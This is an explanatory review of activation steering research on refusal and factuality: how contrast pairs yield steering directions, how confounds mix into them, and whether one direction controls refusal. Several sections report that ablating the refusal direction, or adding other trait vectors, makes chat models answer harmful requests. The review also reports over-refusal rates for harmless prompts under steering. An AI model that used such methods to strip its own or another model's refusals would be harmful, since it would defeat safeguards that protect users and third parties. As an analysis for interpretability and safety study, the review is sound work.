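# Activation steering for refusal and factuality: what contrast pairs encode and how far the directions generalise

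## How contrasting examples become a steering direction

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its prompt or trained weights. Researchers run the model on two sets of examples that differ in some property, record its activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can add or subtract this difference while the model writes to strengthen or weaken the property, or use it to detect the property in new text. Researchers have applied the method to many properties, including refusal (the tendency to decline harmful requests, which developers train into chat models) and factuality (the tendency to make true statements).

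Subtracting one set's average activations from the other's always produces a direction, because any two sets of texts differ somewhat in their average effect on a model. A difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers may be the quantity on which refusal depends, but it may also reflect the subject matter or the phrasing people tend to use when they ask for harmful things. A difference between true and false claims is ambiguous in the same way.

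### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector twice. An attention step first adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step transforms the result and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

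An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 20-token prompt yields 640 activations to choose from. Activations depend on context, which is necessary for representing properties such as truth. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "flat" in "The world is flat". A fixed vector for the word carries no information about whether the sentence is true, but an activation at that position can reflect the whole sentence so far.

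Write h(x) for the activation that a text x produces at a chosen layer and position. For a set P of texts with the property and a set N without it, *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering single word choices, gives the standard formula for the mean difference d:

d = (1/|P|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|N|) Σ h(x⁻)

The first sum runs over the texts in P and the second over those in N. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, two refused requests might have activations (10, 5) and (2, 5), with mean (6, 5), and two answered requests might have (4, 0) and (2, 2), with mean (3, 1). The mean difference is then (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

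Many papers match the texts into pairs, take the difference within each pair, and average the differences across pairs. Braun notes that this gives the same vector as subtracting one overall average from the other. Pairing still matters for choosing the texts, because if both halves of every pair share a topic and wording, those features contribute equally to both averages and largely cancel.

### Adding, removing and reading a direction

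Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. With a = 5, the answered request at (4, 0) moves to (7, 4), a shift as large as the gap between the two averages. Values of a are hard to compare between papers because some add the raw mean difference while others rescale it, and because activations grow longer in later layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. For example, a vector of length 5 added to activations of length 50 is a perturbation of 0.1.

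Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

Here v·h is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It measures how far h extends along v. For the refused request at (10, 5), it is 6 + 4 = 10. Subtracting 10v = (6, 8) from h leaves (4, −3), whose dot product with v is zero.

A probe reads the activation without changing it. It is a linear classifier, which in the simplest case compares v·h with a threshold. In the toy example, the refused requests score 10 and 5.2 and the answered ones 2.4 and 2.8, so a probe with a threshold of 4 labels all four correctly. AUROC measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here the refused request scores higher in all four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If one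 answered request had scored 6, the refused request would score higher in only three of the four pairs, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and for unit vectors it equals their dot product. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) and of 0 with (−0.8, 0.6). In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, two directions drawn uniformly at random will seldom have a cosine further from 0 than about 0.05, so a value of 0.3 is far from chance even though it looks weak.

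Reading a direction and intervening on it support different conclusions. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four levels of evidence. Accurate prediction from activations establishes a correlation. If strengthening or suppressing the direction changes behaviour accordingly, the direction has a causal effect. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient.

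A direction that detects a property well is not necessarily the best one for changing it. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted one probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) in LLaMA-7B. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The unsteered model scored 30.5% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, and steering it in a random direction gave 31.2%. Steering along the probes' weights gave 34.8%, and steering from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones gave 42.3%.

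Results like this help explain why such a crude calculation is still used. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the mean difference as the dominant way to extract a direction, ahead of trained probes and principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences vary most. Raj was still using it in November 2026, on four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination. However, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports better results from another method that also adds a single direction at one layer. When fully tuned, this method beat the other activation-based methods in all 12 settings tried. On the AxBench steering benchmark, its scores were 75% to 151% higher than those of the plain mean difference.

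### Three ways to build the contrast

The formula gives a direction for any two sets of examples, so what the direction means depends on how researchers choose the sets. Most designs vary the prompt, the answer or the instructions that precede the conversation.

The loosest contrast uses different prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions from separate datasets, without pairing them, and recorded activations after the end of each instruction, before the model replied. In an invented example, the harmful instruction is "Write a text message that tricks my uncle into sending me his bank password" and the harmless one is "Write a text message that invites my uncle to a chess evening". The labels describe the requests, not the replies. The researchers then connect the contrast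 to refusal by computing a candidate direction at each layer and position and keeping the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

For factuality, the contrast is between true statements and false ones, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea". Some contrasts labelled as truthfulness instead pair instructions, which are neither true nor false. The example in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs an instruction to summarise an event accurately with one to make up plausible details about it. *AutoLexSteer* warns that the two sides of a contrast between prompts often also differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing.

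Contrastive activation addition keeps the question the same and varies the answer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each question with two options, (A) and (B). They ran the model on two versions of the text that differed only in the final letter, A or B, and recorded the activation at that letter. An invented refusal question might be "Will you write to my landlord that my neighbour broke the window I broke?", with (A) "No, that would blame someone for damage he did not do" and (B) "Of course, here is a letter". For factuality, the question could be "Which planet has the shortest year?", with (A) Mercury and (B) Venus.

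The two examples in a contrast pair differ in their answer letter as well as in behaviour, and their activations separate by letter whatever the question is about. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, so that the mean difference does not simply reflect the difference between A and B. The activations separate by behaviour only deeper in the network. Panickssery and colleagues found that this happens about a third of the way through the layers, and that for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat it happens abruptly at layer 10.

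They then steered Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out questions per behaviour and measured the average probability of the answer option that showed the behaviour. Adding the hallucination vector raised this probability from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.42. Adding the refusal vector raised it from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56.

The persona vector method also keeps the question fixed, but it varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that takes a description of a trait, such as hallucination, and generates prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) details a version of this method. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposed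 system prompts and 40 questions. The target model answers every question under all ten prompts, giving 400 responses. A second model rates how strongly each response shows the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep responses above 50 from the positive prompts and below 50 from the negative ones. They average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then over the responses on each side, and subtract one side's average from the other's.

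A refusal contrast of this kind could, for example, ask "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" once under the instruction "Decline anything that carries the slightest risk" and once under "Help with every ordinary household task". A factuality contrast could ask "Who was the first mayor of Odense?" under either "Say only what you know, and admit gaps" or "Fill any gap with a confident invention". The model writes its own replies, so the two sides can differ in length, tone and content, and every response token contributes to the average. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait. It computes the average activation over the prompt, the average over the response, and the activation at the last prompt token, and it steers with the response average.

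These designs can produce different quantities that share a name. A "refusal" vector built from harmful and harmless prompts compares kinds of request. One built from opposite answers to the same request compares refusing with complying, and one built from system prompts compares a model told to be cautious with the same model told to help. The shared name is not evidence that the resulting directions agree, so their agreement has to be measured.

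### Where the methods came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on learned vectors before chat models existed. Work on word embeddings in 2013 showed that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". By 2016, researchers were moving the internal variables of image generators along a direction that corresponded to smiling. In 2022, researchers produced early steering vectors for language models by running a separate optimisation for each one.

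In 2023 several groups derived steering directions by simple subtraction. In June, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, in which they shifted the outputs of 48 attention heads, each along its own truth-related direction. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. In August, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of its continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

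In October, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering. They mostly extracted directions with principal component analysis, and used one set of tools to read and control honesty, harmlessness and emotion. Contrastive activation addition followed in December. It replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs to average out the noise of any one example, and was used to steer seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination.

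Panickssery and colleagues argued that holding the question constant cancels confounds and isolates the behaviour, but one of their own measurements fits that claim poorly. Subtracting the hallucination vector should, if anything, make a model more factual, but it lowered the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 0.63 to 0.57. Some of this drop may be general damage, since subtracting five of the other six vectors also lowered the probability by between 0.02 and 0.05. Tan and colleagues later ran the method on 40 datasets and found several where adding the vector pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. These results leave open what a direction encodes besides the property in its name, and where it still works when the prompts, the kind of statement, the language or the model differ from those used to produce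 it.

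## Why a difference between examples mixes several properties

A mean difference picks up every feature whose average differs between the two sets of examples, whether or not the researchers meant to vary it. This follows from a common picture of activations, the linear representation hypothesis. On this picture, a model represents each feature of a text as a direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions. Write fᵢ for the direction of feature i and cᵢ(x) for the strength of that feature in text x. Then

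h(x) ≈ b + Σ cᵢ(x) fᵢ

where b is a constant part common to all texts. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

d ≈ Σ (c̄ᵢ⁺ − c̄ᵢ⁻) fᵢ

where c̄ᵢ⁺ and c̄ᵢ⁻ are the average strengths of feature i in the two sets. The constant drops out, and so does any feature with the same average on both sides, however much it varies from text to text. Every other feature stays, in proportion to the gap between its averages. Collecting more examples does not solve the problem. If the harmful prompts in a collection tend to be shorter than the harmless ones, ten thousand examples will show the same gap in length as a hundred, only more precisely.

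### A worked example

A hypothetical model has three perpendicular features: the harmfulness of a request, its imperative wording, and a refusal feature that is high when the model is about to decline.

| Feature | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Imperative wording | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
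| Intention to refuse | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The unmatched difference (0.8, 0.3, 0.85) has length 1.205, so its cosine similarity with pure refusal is 0.85/1.205, or about 0.71. Its cosine similarity is almost as high with harmfulness, at 0.66, and is 0.25 with imperative wording. Adding 5 units of this direction to make the model refuse more therefore adds about 3.5 units of refusal, 3.3 of harmfulness and 1.2 of imperative wording.

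Used as a probe, the same direction clearly separates the examples that produced it, with harmful requests scoring 1.43 on average and harmless ones 0.23. But a harmful request that the model answers, at (0.9, 0.8, 0.05), and a harmless request that it refuses, at (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), both score 0.83. This is the midpoint between the two averages, so the score does not distinguish the refused request from the answered one. High accuracy on the original contrast does not rule out this failure, because the original contrast contains neither kind of request.

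A second source of mixing is that real feature directions are seldom perpendicular. Braun explains that moving an activation along one direction also changes its component along any direction that isn't perpendicular to it. In word embeddings, for instance, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "nurse", because the gender direction overlaps with directions for professions. If harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.4 in the invented model, moving an activation 5 units along the refusal direction would also move it 2 units along the harmfulness direction. Better examples would not remove this overlap. Braun notes that some of it may belong to the features themselves, since toxic text, for example, usually has negative sentiment.

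### What matching removes and what it brings in

The last column of the table shows the effect of matching. Suppose each refused request is paired with one that is about as harmful and similarly worded, but that the model answers. The difference shrinks to (0.05, 0.02, 0.85), and its cosine with pure refusal rises to about 1.00. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) likewise contrasts alternatives for the same input when the dataset supplies them, because this reduces confounding by content. When a dataset has no pairs, it subtracts one overall average from the other. It also gives every question equal weight in the final average.

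But matching introduces its own confounds, because something must lead the model to refuse one of two equally harmful requests and answer the other. The answered requests may more often present the request as fiction, or use a technical term where the refused ones use a common word. In a large unmatched collection, such a feature might be equally common on both sides and cancel, but in the matched set it differs consistently. If it is a fourth feature, perpendicular to the others, with a gap of 0.6, the difference vector's cosine with pure refusal falls from 1.00 to 0.82.

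*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four unusually closely matched requests. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" is filled with a target that does not exist in one version and a real but sensitive target in another. Each version has a control, in which a minimal edit replaces the target with one that the model can properly answer about. Subtracting the control largely removes the effects of topic and sentence structure but leaves the difference between the original target and its replacement. That difference may include features that have little to do with refusing, such as how familiar a name is or how many tokens it takes up.

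How researchers filter pairs also affects the result. Son and colleagues set out to build controls for 384 pairs of refusals and had 269 sets of four left after automated checks. They then kept a set only if all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, which removed about a fifth of the sets. This ensures that the labels match what the models do, but it also favours clear-cut cases, so the resulting directions may be of little use for understanding borderline requests.

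Checks for leftover confounds differ in what they rule out. Son and colleagues tested whether shared templates could explain why the two kinds of refusal have similar activations. They found that the controls were even more similar to each other than the refusals were, at every layer of all six models. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine similarity was 0.938 for the controls and 0.898 for the refusals. Son and colleagues concluded that templates were not the explanation, but the result does not support this well, since shared templates alone would also make the controls at least as similar as the refusals. Their next comparison is more informative because it subtracts each control from its refused partner, which cancels most of the template. The two mean differences that remain still have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they are most similar.

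They also trained a probe for refusal in general and compared it with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. The probe trained on the real labels had an AUROC about 0.45 higher, so it is not merely fitting noise. However, this comparison cannot show whether the probe detects refusal or a confound, because shuffling the labels destroys their link with both.

### A confound planted on purpose

It is hard to measure how much a confound distorts a steering direction in ordinary data, because nobody knows what the direction would be without the confound. In October 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reported an experiment that avoids this problem by introducing a known confound. The researchers took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics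 and the other with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

The steering vector here was the average activation for a concept minus the mean of the averages for all concepts. The same decomposition applies to it, although it is not quite the plain difference between two sets. The steering score combines ratings from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appears, how relevant the text is to the instruction and how fluent the text is, and a low rating on any of the three makes the score low. Steering scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a fall of 46%. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length.

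When the researchers used topic labels to remove the vector's component along the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583. Their own method, which doesn't use topic labels, reached 0.543 and reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071. The method measures how widely the activations for the target concept spread along each direction, subtracts a multiple of the average spread for the other concepts, and keeps only the directions with the most spread left. This removes most of the variation in topic, because topic varies in the other concepts too. A confound that occurs only with the target concept would remain, because nothing in the other examples distinguishes it from that concept.

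The test used ten concepts and one deliberately extreme imbalance, so it shows how much damage a confound can do but doesn't establish the usual amount. But applying the same projection to ordinary mean differences, with no planted confound, raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. Passing the vectors through a model's output layer and listing the highest-scoring words suggests why. For a concept about dates in computer code, the top words for the plain mean difference in Qwen3 8B related to negotiations, conditions and interests, while those for the projected vector were programming terms for dates and times. Such a list can quickly expose a gross confound, although it does not measure how steering changes the text.

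### Token position, layer and selection

The same examples can yield different directions depending on where researchers read the activations. Suppose each prompt in the invented model has 20 tokens, with the same gaps in harmfulness and wording at every token, but the intention to refuse appears only at the last one. At the last token, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.71 with refusal, as before. Averaging over all 20 tokens cuts the refusal gap from 0.85 to about 0.04 and the cosine to 0.05, so the direction then consists almost entirely of harmfulness and wording.

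The token position at which activations are read should therefore suit the property. The topic-skew experiment averaged over all the prompt's tokens, which is reasonable for a topic that runs through a text. Arditi and colleagues read refusal after the end of the instruction, where every prompt contains the same formatting tokens. Those tokens add nothing to the difference, and the model has already processed the whole request. Contrastive activation addition reads activations at the letter of an answer that the model did not write, so they can reflect the content of that answer without reflecting any tendency of the model to behave that way.

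The mix of properties in a direction also depends on the layer it comes from. In experiments by Son and colleagues, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network. Features specific to each kind, such as uncertainty or safety policy, emerged mainly in the upper layers. A refusal direction from a middle layer may therefore contain mostly what all refusals share, while one from a late layer may contain more about the reason for refusing.

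Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions using a test on a validation set of held-out prompts. The test favours directions that contain a refusal component, but it does not remove whatever else they contain. If one layer of the invented model gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.85) and another gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), the test will probably select the first, which contains nearly as much harmfulness as refusal. The choice also depends on which prompts are in the validation set. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) instead fixes three layers in advance, at about 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. This avoids fitting the choice to particular prompts, but does not guarantee that the refusal feature is strong at those layers.

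A direction's effect is still worth testing, because some mean differences do not control the property they are named after. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts each, and counted a direction as valid only if steering with it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for. In two Gemma 3 models, 52 of the 67 behaviours passed, and in Qwen2.5 7B, 47 did. The pairs for the other behaviours also gave a mean difference, but steering with it did not reliably change the behaviour.

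### Vectors for other traits that also shift refusal

If directions mix several properties, a vector built for one trait should often change others. Ong and colleagues measured this by steering with each valid direction and having another language model rate the output on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the combinations of direction and behaviour showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

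Many of the side effects follow a single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, which accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. This pattern does not seem to come simply from the rating model reacting to length, because response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the ratings for length. The ratings have had only limited checking against human judgement. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's own standard on four of them.

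Vectors for other traits can also shift refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models with vectors for traits that have no explicit connection to refusal. Some vectors made the models answer harmful requests more often, and others made them refuse more. A vector that pointed along the refusal direction also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. In the test condition with the clearest effect, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

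A correlation this strong suggests that the overlap with refusal causes the side effect. To test this, the researchers removed the overlap from each vector before steering. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in the rate of harmful answers by only about 15% to 25%. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

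The refusal direction may itself be a mixture, because it comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. In the worked example's invented model, removing the mixed direction (0.66, 0.25, 0.71) from a vector of pure refusal leaves half of the refusal component in place. Removing an impure direction can therefore leave much of the property behind, so the modest reduction does not show how much of the side effect passes through refusal.

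Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal in any of the three models. The estimates were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with margins of error that allow for a weak positive relationship but not a moderate one. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Li, Fastowski and colleagues counted harmful answers under deliberate attempts to weaken refusal, and read their trait vectors at the answer letter. Ong and colleagues rated how strictly the model refused on ordinary and borderline prompts, and read their vectors at the final prompt token. Neither study shows which difference matters. For now, a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector will not affect refusal.

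Cosine similarity is also symmetric, a limitation that better data cannot fix. If steering towards thoroughness makes a model disclose more uncertainty, cosine similarity implies that steering towards disclosing uncertainty will make the model more thorough. Ong and colleagues found that it made Gemma 3 4B less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A fixed set of shared features cannot fully explain this, because the effects also depend on how later layers process the added vector. A side effect therefore does not prove that the original examples contained a confound.

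To allow for the later layers, Ong and colleagues estimated the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

vᵢ is the steering direction, W is a linear map that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and rⱼ is a probe for behaviour j at the later layer. The researchers fit both W and the probes on text from the unsteered model. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It also ranked the side effects better than cosine similarity did, although its rank correlations with the measured effects were only 0.27 to 0.39.

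The later layers may also help explain why similar trait vectors affect refusal differently across models. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built vectors for the five main personality traits used in psychology and steered four models towards various personality profiles. The similarities among the trait vectors followed nearly the same pattern in every model (correlations between models were 0.90 to 0.99), but the vectors' effects on refusal differed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from the refusal direction, and the rate of unsafe answers varied widely with the profile. Across the same profiles, that rate varied by only about two percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and four in Qwen3.5 27B.

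## Whether a single direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusal in each chat model depends on a single direction. Their case has three premises:

1. Adding the direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, so the direction is sufficient for refusal.
2. Removing the direction makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, so the direction is necessary.
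3. Removing the direction changes little else, so the second result does not come from general damage to the model.

The conclusion of "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction can. The paper's evidence supports the first reading much better than the second, and it concerns only refusals of harmful requests.

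### The evidence for the three premises

The experiments covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out instructions to choose among the candidate directions. The chosen direction had to cause refusal when added, suppress it when removed, and have little other effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers then tested it on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless instructions.

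Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions that they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally gives a list, but with the direction added it declined, saying yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Because the model gave a safety reason for refusing a harmless request, the direction may represent a judgement of harm as well as a tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, and note that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

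The models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions without intervention, but far fewer with the direction removed. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because a model could stop using these phrases and still not comply, they also used a separate classifier to judge whether the reply contained harmful content.

To test the third premise, they compared benchmark scores with and without the direction. In the largest model of each family, removing it changed scores for academic knowledge, science questions and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in all five of these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers note that some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the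 topics that models refuse. A tendency to refuse may therefore help a model avoid repeating falsehoods. The direction could also encode something else that affects TruthfulQA scores.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, optimised a vector to increase refusal when added, reduce it when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Across seven models, removing this vector lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 5.6 points for the ordinary mean difference. Both removals suppressed refusal about equally well, so nearly half of the loss from removing the mean difference seems to come from something other than refusal that it also encodes.

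The third premise also depends on how researchers select the direction. Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions that changed behaviour on harmless prompts too much. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had large side effects. So the premise holds for the best candidate in each model but not for harmful-minus-harmless differences in general.

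### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example when a user asks for a summary of a document but forgets to attach it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a model cannot do, such as transcribing audio or answering as if it had a body, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous. Each direction is a mean difference computed from 32 prompts of each type.

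In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reaches 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and falls to −0.06 between incomplete requests and XSTest. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions built from separate samples of one category have average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. If anything, the directions differ more than these figures suggest, because ten of the 11 use harmless prompts from the same pool, and anything peculiar to that pool makes those ten more alike.

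If these directions controlled separate mechanisms, adding each one should have a different effect. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with each direction on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. For five of the directions, the table lists the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Direction built from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
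|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control, because they give nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The results at strength 100 are weak evidence for this, because the model refuses almost everything at that strength and differences between directions would be hard to see. At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across the 11 directions, but much of that gap comes from how strongly each direction acts. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person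 gives 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal at strength 60, and the direction for crimes gives 98% and 66% at strength 30. The directions seem to differ more in how strongly they act than in how well they single out harmful requests.

These figures are better for comparing directions with each other than with the unsteered model. By design, the unsteered model should refuse half of the harmless prompts, yet under weak steering towards refusal the model refused only 20% to 29% of them. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B Chat is an exception to the general pattern. It had almost no effect on refusal, even at the strength where every other direction made the model refuse at least 90% of both kinds of prompt.

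### What remains after removing a direction

Removing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, refusals in the safety categories and XSTest fell from 100% to between 0% and 15%. In the four non-safety categories, 34% to 45% of refusals remained, so more than half depended on the direction.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat also still refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety prompts, depending on the category. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose test prompts that Gemma refused, and the other two models may not have refused all of them to begin with. Llama also still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category, so its safety and non-safety refusals are less clearly separated.

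Joad and colleagues also removed each of the 11 directions in turn and measured how many refusals of all kinds disappeared. In Gemma, removing any one direction eliminated at most about 14% of refusals, and usually almost none, although adding any one of them made the model refuse nearly everything. Each direction is therefore sufficient to cause refusal in Gemma, but most refusals do not depend on any one of them. Removing the general safety direction eliminated only 2% of refusals in this test. This is compatible with the earlier safety result only if the direction removed in that experiment came from different prompts.

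Directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt had larger effects, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared component. Averaged over five random draws, an even mixture ended 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. The effect depended heavily on the sample, with individual draws in Qwen ranging from 17% to 64%. The paper's main summary gives 70% to 87% for the mixed direction, but those figures match directions in its appendix that were built differently.

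Over-refusal fits the single-direction account least well. Joad and colleagues derived a refusal direction from harmful requests that models refuse and an over-refusal direction from harmless requests that they refuse, contrasting each set with harmless requests that they answer. The two directions should be similar if both mainly capture refusal, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10. One reason could be that the usual contrast, which uses harmful requests, also captures harmfulness, which models represent partly separately from refusal. Over-refusal directions are also less stable, since those built from two different datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.15.

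*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports that accounting for 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more principal components for over-refused prompts than for refused harmful prompts. The paper suggests that a few directions may not be enough to capture over-refusal. However, the variance reflects all differences between prompts, including their topics, so a more varied set of prompts would need more components even if the model refused all of them in the same way.

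### Shared and specialised features

The 11 directions also differ in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the steered refusals by stated reason. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person always produced refusals about the model's own limits. The direction from incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear (76%), and the safety directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even for the direction from questions that treat the model as a person.

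In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested how steering affects the wording of refusals when the decision to refuse stays nearly constant. They used ten questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which Gemma 2 9B already declines. Adding the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts raised the frequency of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions. They therefore read the mean difference as a mixture of components, some of which affect how the model refuses. The main test is small, and they repeated it only in a smaller Gemma 2 model, with a similar but weaker result.

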